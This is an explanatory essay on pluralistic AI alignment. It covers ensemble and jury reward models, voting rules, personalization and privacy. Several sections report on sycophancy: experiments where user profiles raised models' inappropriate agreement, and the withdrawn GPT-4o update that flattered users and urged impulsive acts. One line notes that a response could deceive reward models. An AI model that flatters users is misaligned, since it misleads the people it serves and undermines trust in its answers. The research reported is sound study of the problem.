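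This 2023 result concerns how reward models rank prepared answers, not how a chatbot behaves after being trained with those models. Later researchers have tested the idea on other kinds of disagreement and tried alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found that distributional models were better than ordinary ones at distinguishing divided raters from united ones, though they still made many mistakes. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe other approaches. Some researchers keep a single reward but train the language model less aggressively on it, while others train several rewards, typically one for each cluster of similar raters.

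### Why a spread is not enough

A spread shows that raters differ but not who holds which view. If two responses have wide spreads, a developer can't tell whether the same people dislike both or whether each response would please the people who dislike the other. The difference matters to anyone who wants to offer users a choice between the two.

Separate spreads can't reproduce some simple patterns of preference. One involves a long answer and a short one, each in a clean copy and a copy full of typos. Everyone prefers the clean copy when the length is the same. Length matters more than typos to all the raters, but half prefer the long answer and half prefer the short one.

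A distributional model draws each response's score independently. For the clean long answer always to beat its faulty copy, its lowest possible score must be above the copy's highest, and the same is true for the short answers. However the scores are spread, at least one clean answer must then always beat the faulty copy of the other length, even though half the raters prefer that copy. Two scoring functions, one for people who want long answers and one for people who want short ones, describe these raters perfectly.

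### Several rewards whose votes match the raters' votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of reward functions, called an ensemble, with weights that add up to 1. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. The researchers measure an imperfect ensemble's error as the average squared difference between these two figures.

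Two functions are enough for the A, B and C example. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.45. Adding the weights gives a share of 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C, and 1 for B over C. All three shares are correct, whereas the pooled reward got all three wrong. No other mixture of rankings fits these shares, so the ensemble recovers the two real groups without data on who made each comparison.

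That depends on the example. Suppose half the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, so every pair splits evenly. An ensemble that gives half its weight to B over A over C, and half to C over A over B, also splits every pair evenly, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet no rater holds either ranking, so every member of a calibrated ensemble can match nobody, just as a pooled reward can. A, the favourite of half the raters, comes first in neither ranking. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons can't identify the real mixture of preferences when they don't record who made them, and that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices.

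The ensemble needn't be large. If we pick k raters at random and weight their rewards equally, the expected squared error in the ensemble's estimate of p, the share of all raters who prefer one response to another, is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some choice of k raters must do at least as well as this average. Twenty-five reward functions can therefore bring the average squared error down to 0.01, a typical error of about ten percentage points, no matter how many raters or responses there are.

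This proves that a small ensemble exists, but developers don't have the raters' complete rewards to draw from. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt when the exact share of raters who prefer each response is known. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximate one in stages. They train the first reward model on these shares. They then keep the existing models fixed, train the next one on the remaining error, adjust the weight given to each model, and repeat. The method needs several judgments on each pair of responses, so it won't work if a developer has removed the minority's votes from the data.

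They tested it on four datasets, building ensembles of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B. In one dataset, the judgments came from AI models instead of people. On prompts held back from training, two to four reward models were enough to match the raters' shares more closely than any single ranking could, and improvement slowed after about six. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed less on summaries of Reddit posts.

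A single ranking is easy to beat in this comparison because it is treated as giving the majority's choice a probability of 1 on every pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward predicts probabilities that can be much closer to the real shares. In the A, B and C example, the average squared error is 0.135 for the majority's ranking and about 0.03 for the ordinary pooled reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles predict disagreement better than ordinary reward models do. The clearer advantage of ensembles is that a developer can train a separate language model on each function, which avoids the single dominant answer that strong training on one reward produces.

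Some functions in an ensemble could represent views that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when disagreement is common. To count as an outlier, a function must disagree with raters more than twice as often as the best possible function does. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, an average of 63 percent of raters choose the more popular answer on each pair, so even the best function disagrees with raters 37 percent of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than 74 percent of the time, but a function that chose the minority's answer on every pair would disagree only 63 percent of the time. No function can therefore count as an outlier in this dataset, however objectionable it is.

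### Juries of reward models

If a developer does know who made each comparison, the functions can stand for particular people. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed something similar for content moderation in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system predicts how individual annotators would label a comment. Its user chooses the mix of people on a jury, and the jury's predicted labels determine the decision. Forums for new mothers and for war veterans could then openly apply different standards by choosing different juries.

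Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea of a jury to language models and adds a way to update it:

1. The developer learns shared features and personal weights from labelled comparisons, as in the method of Barreto and colleagues. Each rater then has a small reward model that can serve as a juror.
2. When a request arrives, the language model writes several possible responses. Each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user gets.
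3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the old features, estimates only the new people's weights, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The last step is meant to stop a system from preserving the values of the time when it was trained. Freedman asks readers to imagine that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and that everyone still used it with its original values.

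Freedman tested the voting with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each juror gave different weights to six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set the typical weights by hand, with more weight on authority and purity in the earlier periods. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She drew 200 juries of each kind and applied four voting rules to their rankings: plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and Copeland. Plurality picks the response with the most first places, while instant-runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest.

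When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. The table covers juries drawn equally from all three centuries. It lists the number of the response that won most often and the percentage of juries that chose it.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
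| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

On the first two questions, the rules that count first places usually chose the answer that the purely sixteenth-century juries preferred, while Borda and Copeland usually chose the twentieth-century juries' answer. The jurors' rewards were the same under all four rules, so this difference came entirely from how the system combined them. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, instant-runoff voting chose its most frequent winner in only 41 percent of juries.

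Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the winner. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that the sixteenth-century answer about gender equality deserved to win. A developer would have to defend the rule, and the inclusion of those jurors, separately.

These results come from three questions and invented jurors, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often the choice of rule would matter among real people. The update step also has a limit that the simulation couldn't reveal. New jurors add new weights but no new features, so, like the woman who disliked idioms, they can't express a concern that the original features don't measure. Freedman proves a bound on how far a regularly renewed jury can fall behind the population, but the bound covers only the part of people's values that the original features can express.

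She also suggests that a jury may be harder for an AI system to deceive, because a response has to score well with many reward models at once. But the jurors share their features, so if a feature meant to measure accuracy also rewards confident wording, every juror that gives weight to that feature will make the same mistake.

### When the system must give one answer

An ensemble or a jury contains several rankings, so a system that must give one answer needs a rule for choosing among them. Park and colleagues treat choosing that rule as a separate problem, which arises only after a developer has learned each person's reward.

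In the A, B and C example, the result depends heavily on the rule. As the two earlier tables of utilities showed, the same rankings fit both a larger group that hardly minds getting B and a larger group that badly wants A. The next table applies four rules to those two cases.

| Rule | Larger group hardly minds B | Larger group badly wants A |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | A |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | A |
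| Pick a reward at random by its weight | A 55%, B 45% | A 55%, B 45% |
| Offer a list of two | A and B | A and B |

The first two rules depend on how strongly people feel, and keeping two separate rankings hasn't supplied that information.

In 2024, Chakraborty and coauthors proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters it serves worst. Halpern and colleagues write that the method learns a reward for each cluster of raters and can protect minorities from being outweighed. It differs most from averaging when a minority is small. Suppose 99 percent of people value A at 1 and B at 0.3, while the other 1 percent value A at 0.2 and B at 1. Averaging chooses A, which scores 0.992 against 0.307 for B. MaxMin-RLHF chooses B for everybody, because the worst-off group gets 0.3 from B and only 0.2 from A.

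That might be right if A would seriously harm the minority, but it seems excessive if the minority merely dislikes the formatting. The rule also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. In the earlier example with detail and clarity, the larger group's rewards for A, B and C were 4, 3 and 1, and the smaller group's were −2, 1 and −1. The worst-off rule picks B. Adding 6 to all of the smaller group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the rule then picks A. Someone therefore has to decide when the two groups count as equally well off before using the rule.

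People could also exploit the rule by exaggerating how badly an answer serves them. Park and colleagues propose a partial remedy for a related danger. Their raters divide 100 percent among the possible responses to show how much they like each one. A system of costs makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy, assuming raters respond to them as the theory predicts.

**Random sampling** needs no information about intensity. The system picks a scoring function at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives the response that function ranks first. Over many requests, A appears 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent. A maximal lottery would always give A.

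Sampling gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but it doesn't match answers to the people who want them. A random user gets their favourite about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.505). In about a quarter of all cases, a user in the smaller group gets A, which that group ranks last. Giving everyone B would avoid that, though slightly fewer people would get their favourite.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues recommends sampling particularly for creative work, where it stops a chatbot from telling everyone the same story. Sampling, like proportionality, makes little sense for questions of fact. The paper on calibrated ensembles itself suggests that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may often be safer than reproducing the population's opinions.

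**Showing several answers**, here both A and B, lets every user take their favourite, whichever table of utilities is correct. Of the four rules, this one depends least on guesses about what people want. It takes more computing power and more of the user's time, and it works only if the user can judge the options. A user can choose between two wedding speeches, but probably not between two readings of an X-ray. The rule also doesn't suit an AI agent that has to book one hotel for a group of travellers, because the agent can't hand over a list at the end.

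A list also has limited space. If there are ten groups and only three places, the developer needs a rule for choosing what to include. That rule might favour the largest groups, the most distinctive views or the broadest coverage.

### How much aggregation remains

The final choice involves no aggregation only when users can get different answers, either by picking from a list or by selecting the reward function that suits them. Even then, each function combines many people's preferences. With eight functions and millions of chatbot users, each function represents a large group that may not really exist. Dividing the population into eight makes the compromises smaller, but people with unusual tastes may still find that none of the eight suits them.

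The weights are also a form of aggregation. In the A, B and C example, 0.55 and 0.45 are the shares of raters in each group, so recruiting different raters would change both the weights and the results of sampling. An ensemble calibrated to forty contractors reproduces their disagreements, which may not resemble those among the users.

When everyone must get the same answer, these methods aggregate at a later stage, where the aggregation is easier to inspect. This helps with the accountability complaint, because a critic who saw the jurors' rankings could show that response 6 won under instant-runoff voting and that response 8 would have won under Borda. With a pooled reward, Borda scoring is a by-product of the training loss, and a critic would need the original comparisons, with the raters' labels, to work out what another rule would have chosen.

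The benefit depends on what the company discloses. Users would learn no more from a private jury with an unpublished voting rule than they do from a pooled reward. Publishing them would let users object to the jury or the rule, but it wouldn't settle who has the right to change either.

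## What would be given up by representing each person separately?

Even a perfect personal reward model would measure only how well an answer suits one user. But some answers affect people who never asked for them, and some are useful because the user wouldn't have chosen them. Developers would also have to train each model on far less data, much of it private.

### Messages to other people

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant who is two weeks late with the rent, and it produces two drafts. One proposes a payment plan, and the other threatens eviction. If the landlord likes threats, a reward model that represents only him will score the second draft higher. The tenant's interests affect the score only as far as the landlord cares about them.

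*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes that a system faces a problem of social choice whenever its decisions affect more than one person. If everyone has a separate reward, the system still faces this problem and settles it in favour of whoever made the request. The closest rule in the paper is random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random for each decision and does what that person wants. In the worst case, this achieves only a tiny fraction of possible welfare, because the weak preferences of many people override the strong preferences of a few.

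In a hypothetical building, each of a hundred residents can ask an AI system to play music in the stairwell. Ninety-nine of them gain 1 unit of welfare from the music, and the other, a nurse who sleeps during the day, loses 200, so the music leaves the residents 101 units worse off in total. Yet if everyone is equally likely to decide, the music plays 99 percent of the time. This pattern didn't generally arise in the paper's four sets of real preferences, which concern kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers.

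Pooling may not help the tenant much either. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each request and following that rater's choice, so the tenant's interests count if some raters choose with tenants in mind. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request, which puts each of them in the landlord's position. Any protection for the tenant would have to come from the raters who judged harmlessness.

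Gârbacea replies that developers should personalize only behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as style, tone and emphasis, and should keep the same rules for everyone where other people could be harmed. This would stop the chatbot from inventing a debt. It doesn't settle the landlord's case, because the tone of a letter mainly affects its recipient. Developers would need separate rules for text the user will read and text the user will send.

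That seems feasible, since people usually say whom a letter is for. The chatbot also doesn't have to weigh both sides equally. A solicitor writing for a landlord is supposed to favour him, but may not lie to the tenant. So the third party needs some shared limits on what the chatbot will write, and a pooled reward isn't the only way to set them.

### When two people ask the same question

Two people who ask for a limerick about a cat can get different ones without either losing anything. If they ask whether a painkiller is safe with their blood-pressure tablets, the wording can differ, but the answer should differ only if their medical circumstances do. Kazeev and Phan's *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) draws this line between adapting the presentation and changing the answer. One of its examples is the question "Is this contract enforceable?" The right answer depends on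 the country, so treating people equally means giving different answers in different countries, but not giving a more encouraging answer to someone who enjoys encouragement.

Emphasis is harder to classify. Suppose two tenants in the same city ask a chatbot how to get a deposit back. One has always preferred short answers, so the chatbot leaves out the deadline for making a claim, and she misses it. The other is told the deadline. Everything the first tenant read was true, but a legal right is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to exercise it.

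Gârbacea would let a system personalize emphasis, among other things, which is probably too permissive for questions about rights or safety. Pharmacists can talk to each customer differently, but everyone who buys the same medicine gets the same printed warnings. A developer could similarly list the points that every answer about deposits must contain and let the system personalize the rest.

Mistakes are also easier to find when everyone gets the same answers. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong deadline, one journalist can discover the error, and correcting it helps all users. With a separate reward model for each person, the journalist would learn mainly what the chatbot tells people like her.

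Gârbacea answers that pooled systems already behave inconsistently across users and contexts. That is true, but a user who gets a different answer by chance may notice when they ask again, whereas one whose answers always lean towards their own politics can ask many times without noticing.

### Learning to flatter

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. A personal reward model could learn this habit from the user's choices. Suppose a man prefers praise for his business plan to criticism of its main flaw in seven comparisons out of ten, while raters in general prefer the praise in only four. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β is 5, training on his own reward makes it praise the plan about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for training on the pooled reward.

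The pool protects this man only because most raters prefer the criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether this holds in three collections of human comparisons. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each response agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

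Some of this preference for agreement is reasonable, because the user was often right. Moral or interpersonal claims that the grader had marked as invalid are more revealing. For those claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. So whether pooling restrains flattery depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them.

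### Do profiles make chatbots more agreeable?

No large experiment covered here trained a separate reward for each person and then measured flattery. The available studies give an existing chatbot information about the user along with the request, as memory features do. They show how that information changes the chatbot's responses, which is related to the effect of training a separate reward for each person but not the same.

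Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing. Each message came from an invented person and contained a claim that the researchers labelled as false, contested or impossible to verify. They counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged, first with no information about the user and then with various additions.

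| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| A profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 points |
| A profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.45 points |

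A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come just from adding a description of a person. The user's own profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This range suggests that developers can largely prevent the problem. The researchers designed the messages to provoke agreement, and they describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

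Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between their chatbot and 38 students at American colleges, who each asked it an average of 90 questions. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without information from these conversations. An AI judge checked whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

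Adding a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by a reported 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, although that model became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. The sample is small and includes only students, but the variation between models matches the larger experiment.

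The most favourable evidence for personalization comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of users, covering traits such as age, education and personality, and had another AI model compare the answers with ordinary ones. The personalized answers generally offered more emotional support. Whether they also gave way to the user's opinions depended on the situation:

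- On 250 requests for personal advice, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often, typically by offering another explanation based on the user's traits.
- On 250 moral disputes in which other people had blamed the user, the models were no more likely to accept the user's account or excuse the user.
- In debates, the models became more open to the user's position.
- On factual questions, personalization had no systematic effect.

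In a ten-round debate, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent appealed to detailed personal experience than in response to generic arguments. An advocate of personalized reward models can therefore argue that knowing a user sometimes improves honest advice. A doctor who knows that a patient tends to play down his symptoms can press him harder. But the advice improves only if the chatbot uses what it knows to decide what the user needs to hear, and a reward fitted to the user's choices gives it an incentive to use that knowledge differently.

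### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

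The update had added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The new reward in this episode combined feedback from many users to train one model for all of them, so this was a failure of pooled feedback, though people sometimes cite it as a warning against giving users what they want. OpenAI adds that a user's stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT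 each week, "a single default can't capture every preference," and offered more personalization as part of the remedy, including a choice of default personalities.

Personal reward models would have spared the users who disliked the flattery, because their own thumbs-down would have been enough to stop it. Users who enjoyed it would have been worse off, because nobody else's disapproval would have restrained the model. Either way, a click made seconds after reading an answer is poor evidence of whether the advice was good.

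### Narrower views

A chatbot can also narrow someone's outlook by describing the world as they already see it, even without flattering them. Jain and colleagues had their participants rate political explanations that two models wrote with and without access to the participant's earlier conversations. Access made the explanations match people's views more closely only when the model could work out what those views were. In those cases, the ratings rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

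The study examined what chatbots write and didn't measure whether the participants' opinions changed. Kelley and Riedl cite work on flattery by Cheng and coauthors that did measure effects on people. Flattering answers led users to judge their own behaviour as more righteous and made them less willing to repair a quarrel. That supports the worry about uncritical agreement, but it doesn't show that personalization narrows political views over months or years.

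Pooling carries the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions increased by nearly 70 percent after prolonged use of language models. If millions of people get their arguments from the same source, they may end up with a smaller range of arguments as a group, even if each person encounters some new ones.

She would personalize answers as long as people keep meeting different views. She adds that many users don't want to live in a filter bubble, so a system could learn that preference too. But users may say in a survey that they want to hear the other side and then pick the congenial answer in every comparison. Someone has to decide which of these preferences should guide the system, and can't do so from the comparisons.

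### Less data about each person

Pooling people's comparisons makes a reward less noisy but biases it for anyone who differs from the average. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A personal reward avoids the bias but has higher variance, because it rests on few comparisons and would come out differently if the person answered another set.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a single trait. Suppose people pick the more detailed of two answers 60 percent of the time on average, and this rate varies from person to person with variance τ². Each person makes n choices, and the variance of a single choice by one person is s² on average. Estimating everyone's rate as 60 percent gives an expected squared error of τ². Estimating each person's rate from only their own choices gives an error of s²/n, which is smaller only if n is greater than s²/τ².

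A developer can also combine the person's own answers with the average. The best mix gives the person's answers a weight of n / (n + s²/τ²) and the average the rest. The table shows each method's typical error in percentage points, and its first column gives the standard deviation between people.

| Variation between people | Answers per person | Own answers only | Average for everyone | Best mix |
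|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 points | 50 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 points | 10 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| 20 points | 50 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

When people differ by about 10 points, it takes more than 23 answers before someone's own record is a better guide than the average, and when they differ by 20 points, it takes more than five. A real reward model needs more answers because it has to estimate many traits at once.

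The mix is never worse than either extreme on average, which is a good reply to the objection about noise. But its estimates are less accurate for unusual people. In the first row, a person's own ten answers get a weight of only 30 percent, so someone who really picks the detailed answer 20 percent of the time will, on average, get an estimate of 48 percent. The people whom pooling served worst therefore have to answer the most questions before the system serves them well. Grouping similar users, as Park and colleagues also propose, would help them if enough others share their tastes.

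Developers might instead ask an AI model to guess the missing answers. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this when the guesses are better for some people than for others. Their method collects real answers for a limited number of comparisons and has the AI model guess the rest from a description of each person. It prioritises the real answers that would add most, giving extra weight to people whom the guesses represent badly and to any group the developer has chosen to favour.

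In a test of the method on artificial people with known preferences, models trained with real answers for 20 percent of the comparisons recovered 75 to 86 percent of the predictive accuracy lost by relying entirely on guesses. This makes the shortage of data look less severe, although artificial people are probably easier to predict than real ones.

A developer who represents people separately also has to decide how much weight to give each one before learning anyone's reward. In one setting that Ding and colleagues used, the same small improvement counts about four times as much for someone whose labels score 0.6 for accuracy as for someone at 0.9, and it counts double for members of the favoured group. They also prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could have met both groups' needs.

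### Privacy and manipulation

Personalization needs a record of every user, not just comparisons from some raters. Gârbacea warns that even innocuous preferences about style and subject can reveal someone's politics, health, finances or sexual orientation. In a study by Jain and colleagues, 71 percent of participants confirmed that GPT 4.1 Mini inferred their political views at least somewhat accurately after two weeks of ordinary use. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 45 percent.

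Gârbacea recommends collecting less data, keeping it on users' own devices where possible, and adding random noise to hide individual answers. Noise makes estimates much less accurate when each person supplies so little data. In a classic survey method, people toss a coin before answering. On heads they answer honestly, and on tails they pick an answer at random, so nobody who sees an answer can be sure it was sincere. The developer can correct for the random answers on average. But if someone honestly prefers the clearer response 80 percent of the time, the typical error in estimating that rate from twenty comparisons rises from about 9 percentage points to 21. The extra error would hardly matter in a pool of 100,000 answers.

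Keeping the data on the user's device avoids this problem, as long as the developer never needs to see the user's weights. It also limits the danger of misuse, since a model of what someone likes is useful to anyone who wants to sell them something or win their vote. A fraudster with access to it could write a thousand messages and send the one the model scores highest. Gârbacea also worries that a system might gradually shift people's preferences in a profitable direction and then claim to be serving them.

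She replies that a pooled system manipulates people too, by making them all more alike. This seems too broad a use of "manipulates". A uniform default may influence everyone, but it can't be tailored to use the argument most likely to work on one lonely or frightened person, and critics can examine it by using the product themselves.

Personal rewards do resist another kind of manipulation better than pooled ones. Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences to a pooled system. But if a user's comparisons affect only the answers that user gets, exaggerating just makes those answers worse.

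### Personalization within limits

Most supporters of personalization accept that some things should stay the same for everyone. In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and coauthors proposed letting users adapt a language model within limits set by governments and organisations. Gârbacea calls her version "bounded personalization". Kazeev and Phan reject people's preferences as the main target, but they arrive at a similar division between what stays the same for everyone and what can vary.

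| | Gârbacea | Kazeev and Phan |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the user | Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise | Language, formality and local conventions |
| Adapt with some restrictions | Sensitive or value-laden subjects, vulnerable users | Trade-offs with no objectively right answer, such as growth against conservation |
| Keep the same for everyone | Accuracy, safety-critical information, protection of other people | Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness |

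Limits of this kind answer several objections to separate rewards. A rule of honesty would let a chatbot write the landlord a firm letter but not a false one. In Kazeev and Phan's example, the chatbot may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They would apply the same rule when a lie might benefit the user. A system that aimed only at good results might learn to exaggerate a treatment's chances of success so that patients kept taking it, and an absolute ban on deception would prevent that.

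*Algorithmic Impact* formalises limits by having the developer maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. In a test on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers, both pooled training and the rule with the highest average, used without a floor, left some people worse off than a random choice between responses would have. Adding a floor kept such losses within the chosen amount but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more.

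To enforce such a floor, the developer needs a separate estimate of each person's preferences. Representing people separately can therefore protect third parties as well as endanger them. The nurse in the building with the music would benefit from a system with an estimate of how much the noise bothered her, if the system used it when responding to other people's requests.

### Who sets the limits?

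Gârbacea suggests "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", as in a legal system, but she doesn't say whose deliberation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that choosing the floors gives power to whoever does it, and leaves open who that should be. If one company chooses, its staff impose their judgment on everyone. If a group chooses, somebody has to combine the members' opinions, so setting the floors still requires aggregation.

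Kazeev and Phan try to avoid this by choosing limits that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They argue that accuracy depends on reality, and honesty on what the system itself takes to be true. This works reasonably well for facts like the boiling point of water, but it doesn't tell a developer which true facts about deposits every tenant must see. Kazeev and Phan also concede that developers can't make the limits absolute, because users would abandon an assistant that objected to every sales pitch. Somebody therefore has to choose a compromise on how strictly to enforce them.

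A more promising reply is that people can agree on limits more easily than on every answer. There are far fewer limits to settle, and people can support the same one for different reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both forbid a chatbot from helping with a murder. Many limits also fall on a single scale from strict to lax, where Duncan Black's result makes majority cycles less of a worry. Unlike raters, people who vote on a written limit know what rule they are choosing.

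But the agreement may be shallow. Participants in OpenAI's international survey disagreed with the company's rules most often on subjects that one would expect to need limits, such as political and sexual content. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. They also note that substantial minorities in rich democracies reject evolution or the safety of vaccines. They use these figures to argue against following public preferences, but the figures are also evidence against the hope that nearly everyone would endorse lawfulness and accuracy as limits.

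People can probably agree on extreme cases, such as instructions for a massacre. They will disagree more about where a rule against harm begins to restrict ordinary medical advice, or how much a landlord's letter may frighten a tenant. Personalization would still leave many questions to each person, including most of those about length and format. The remaining questions matter more, because a user can change a default tone they dislike, while a limit also binds people who think it is a mistake. A group that sets limits therefore needs a better claim to decide than raters do when choosing between two styles of answer.
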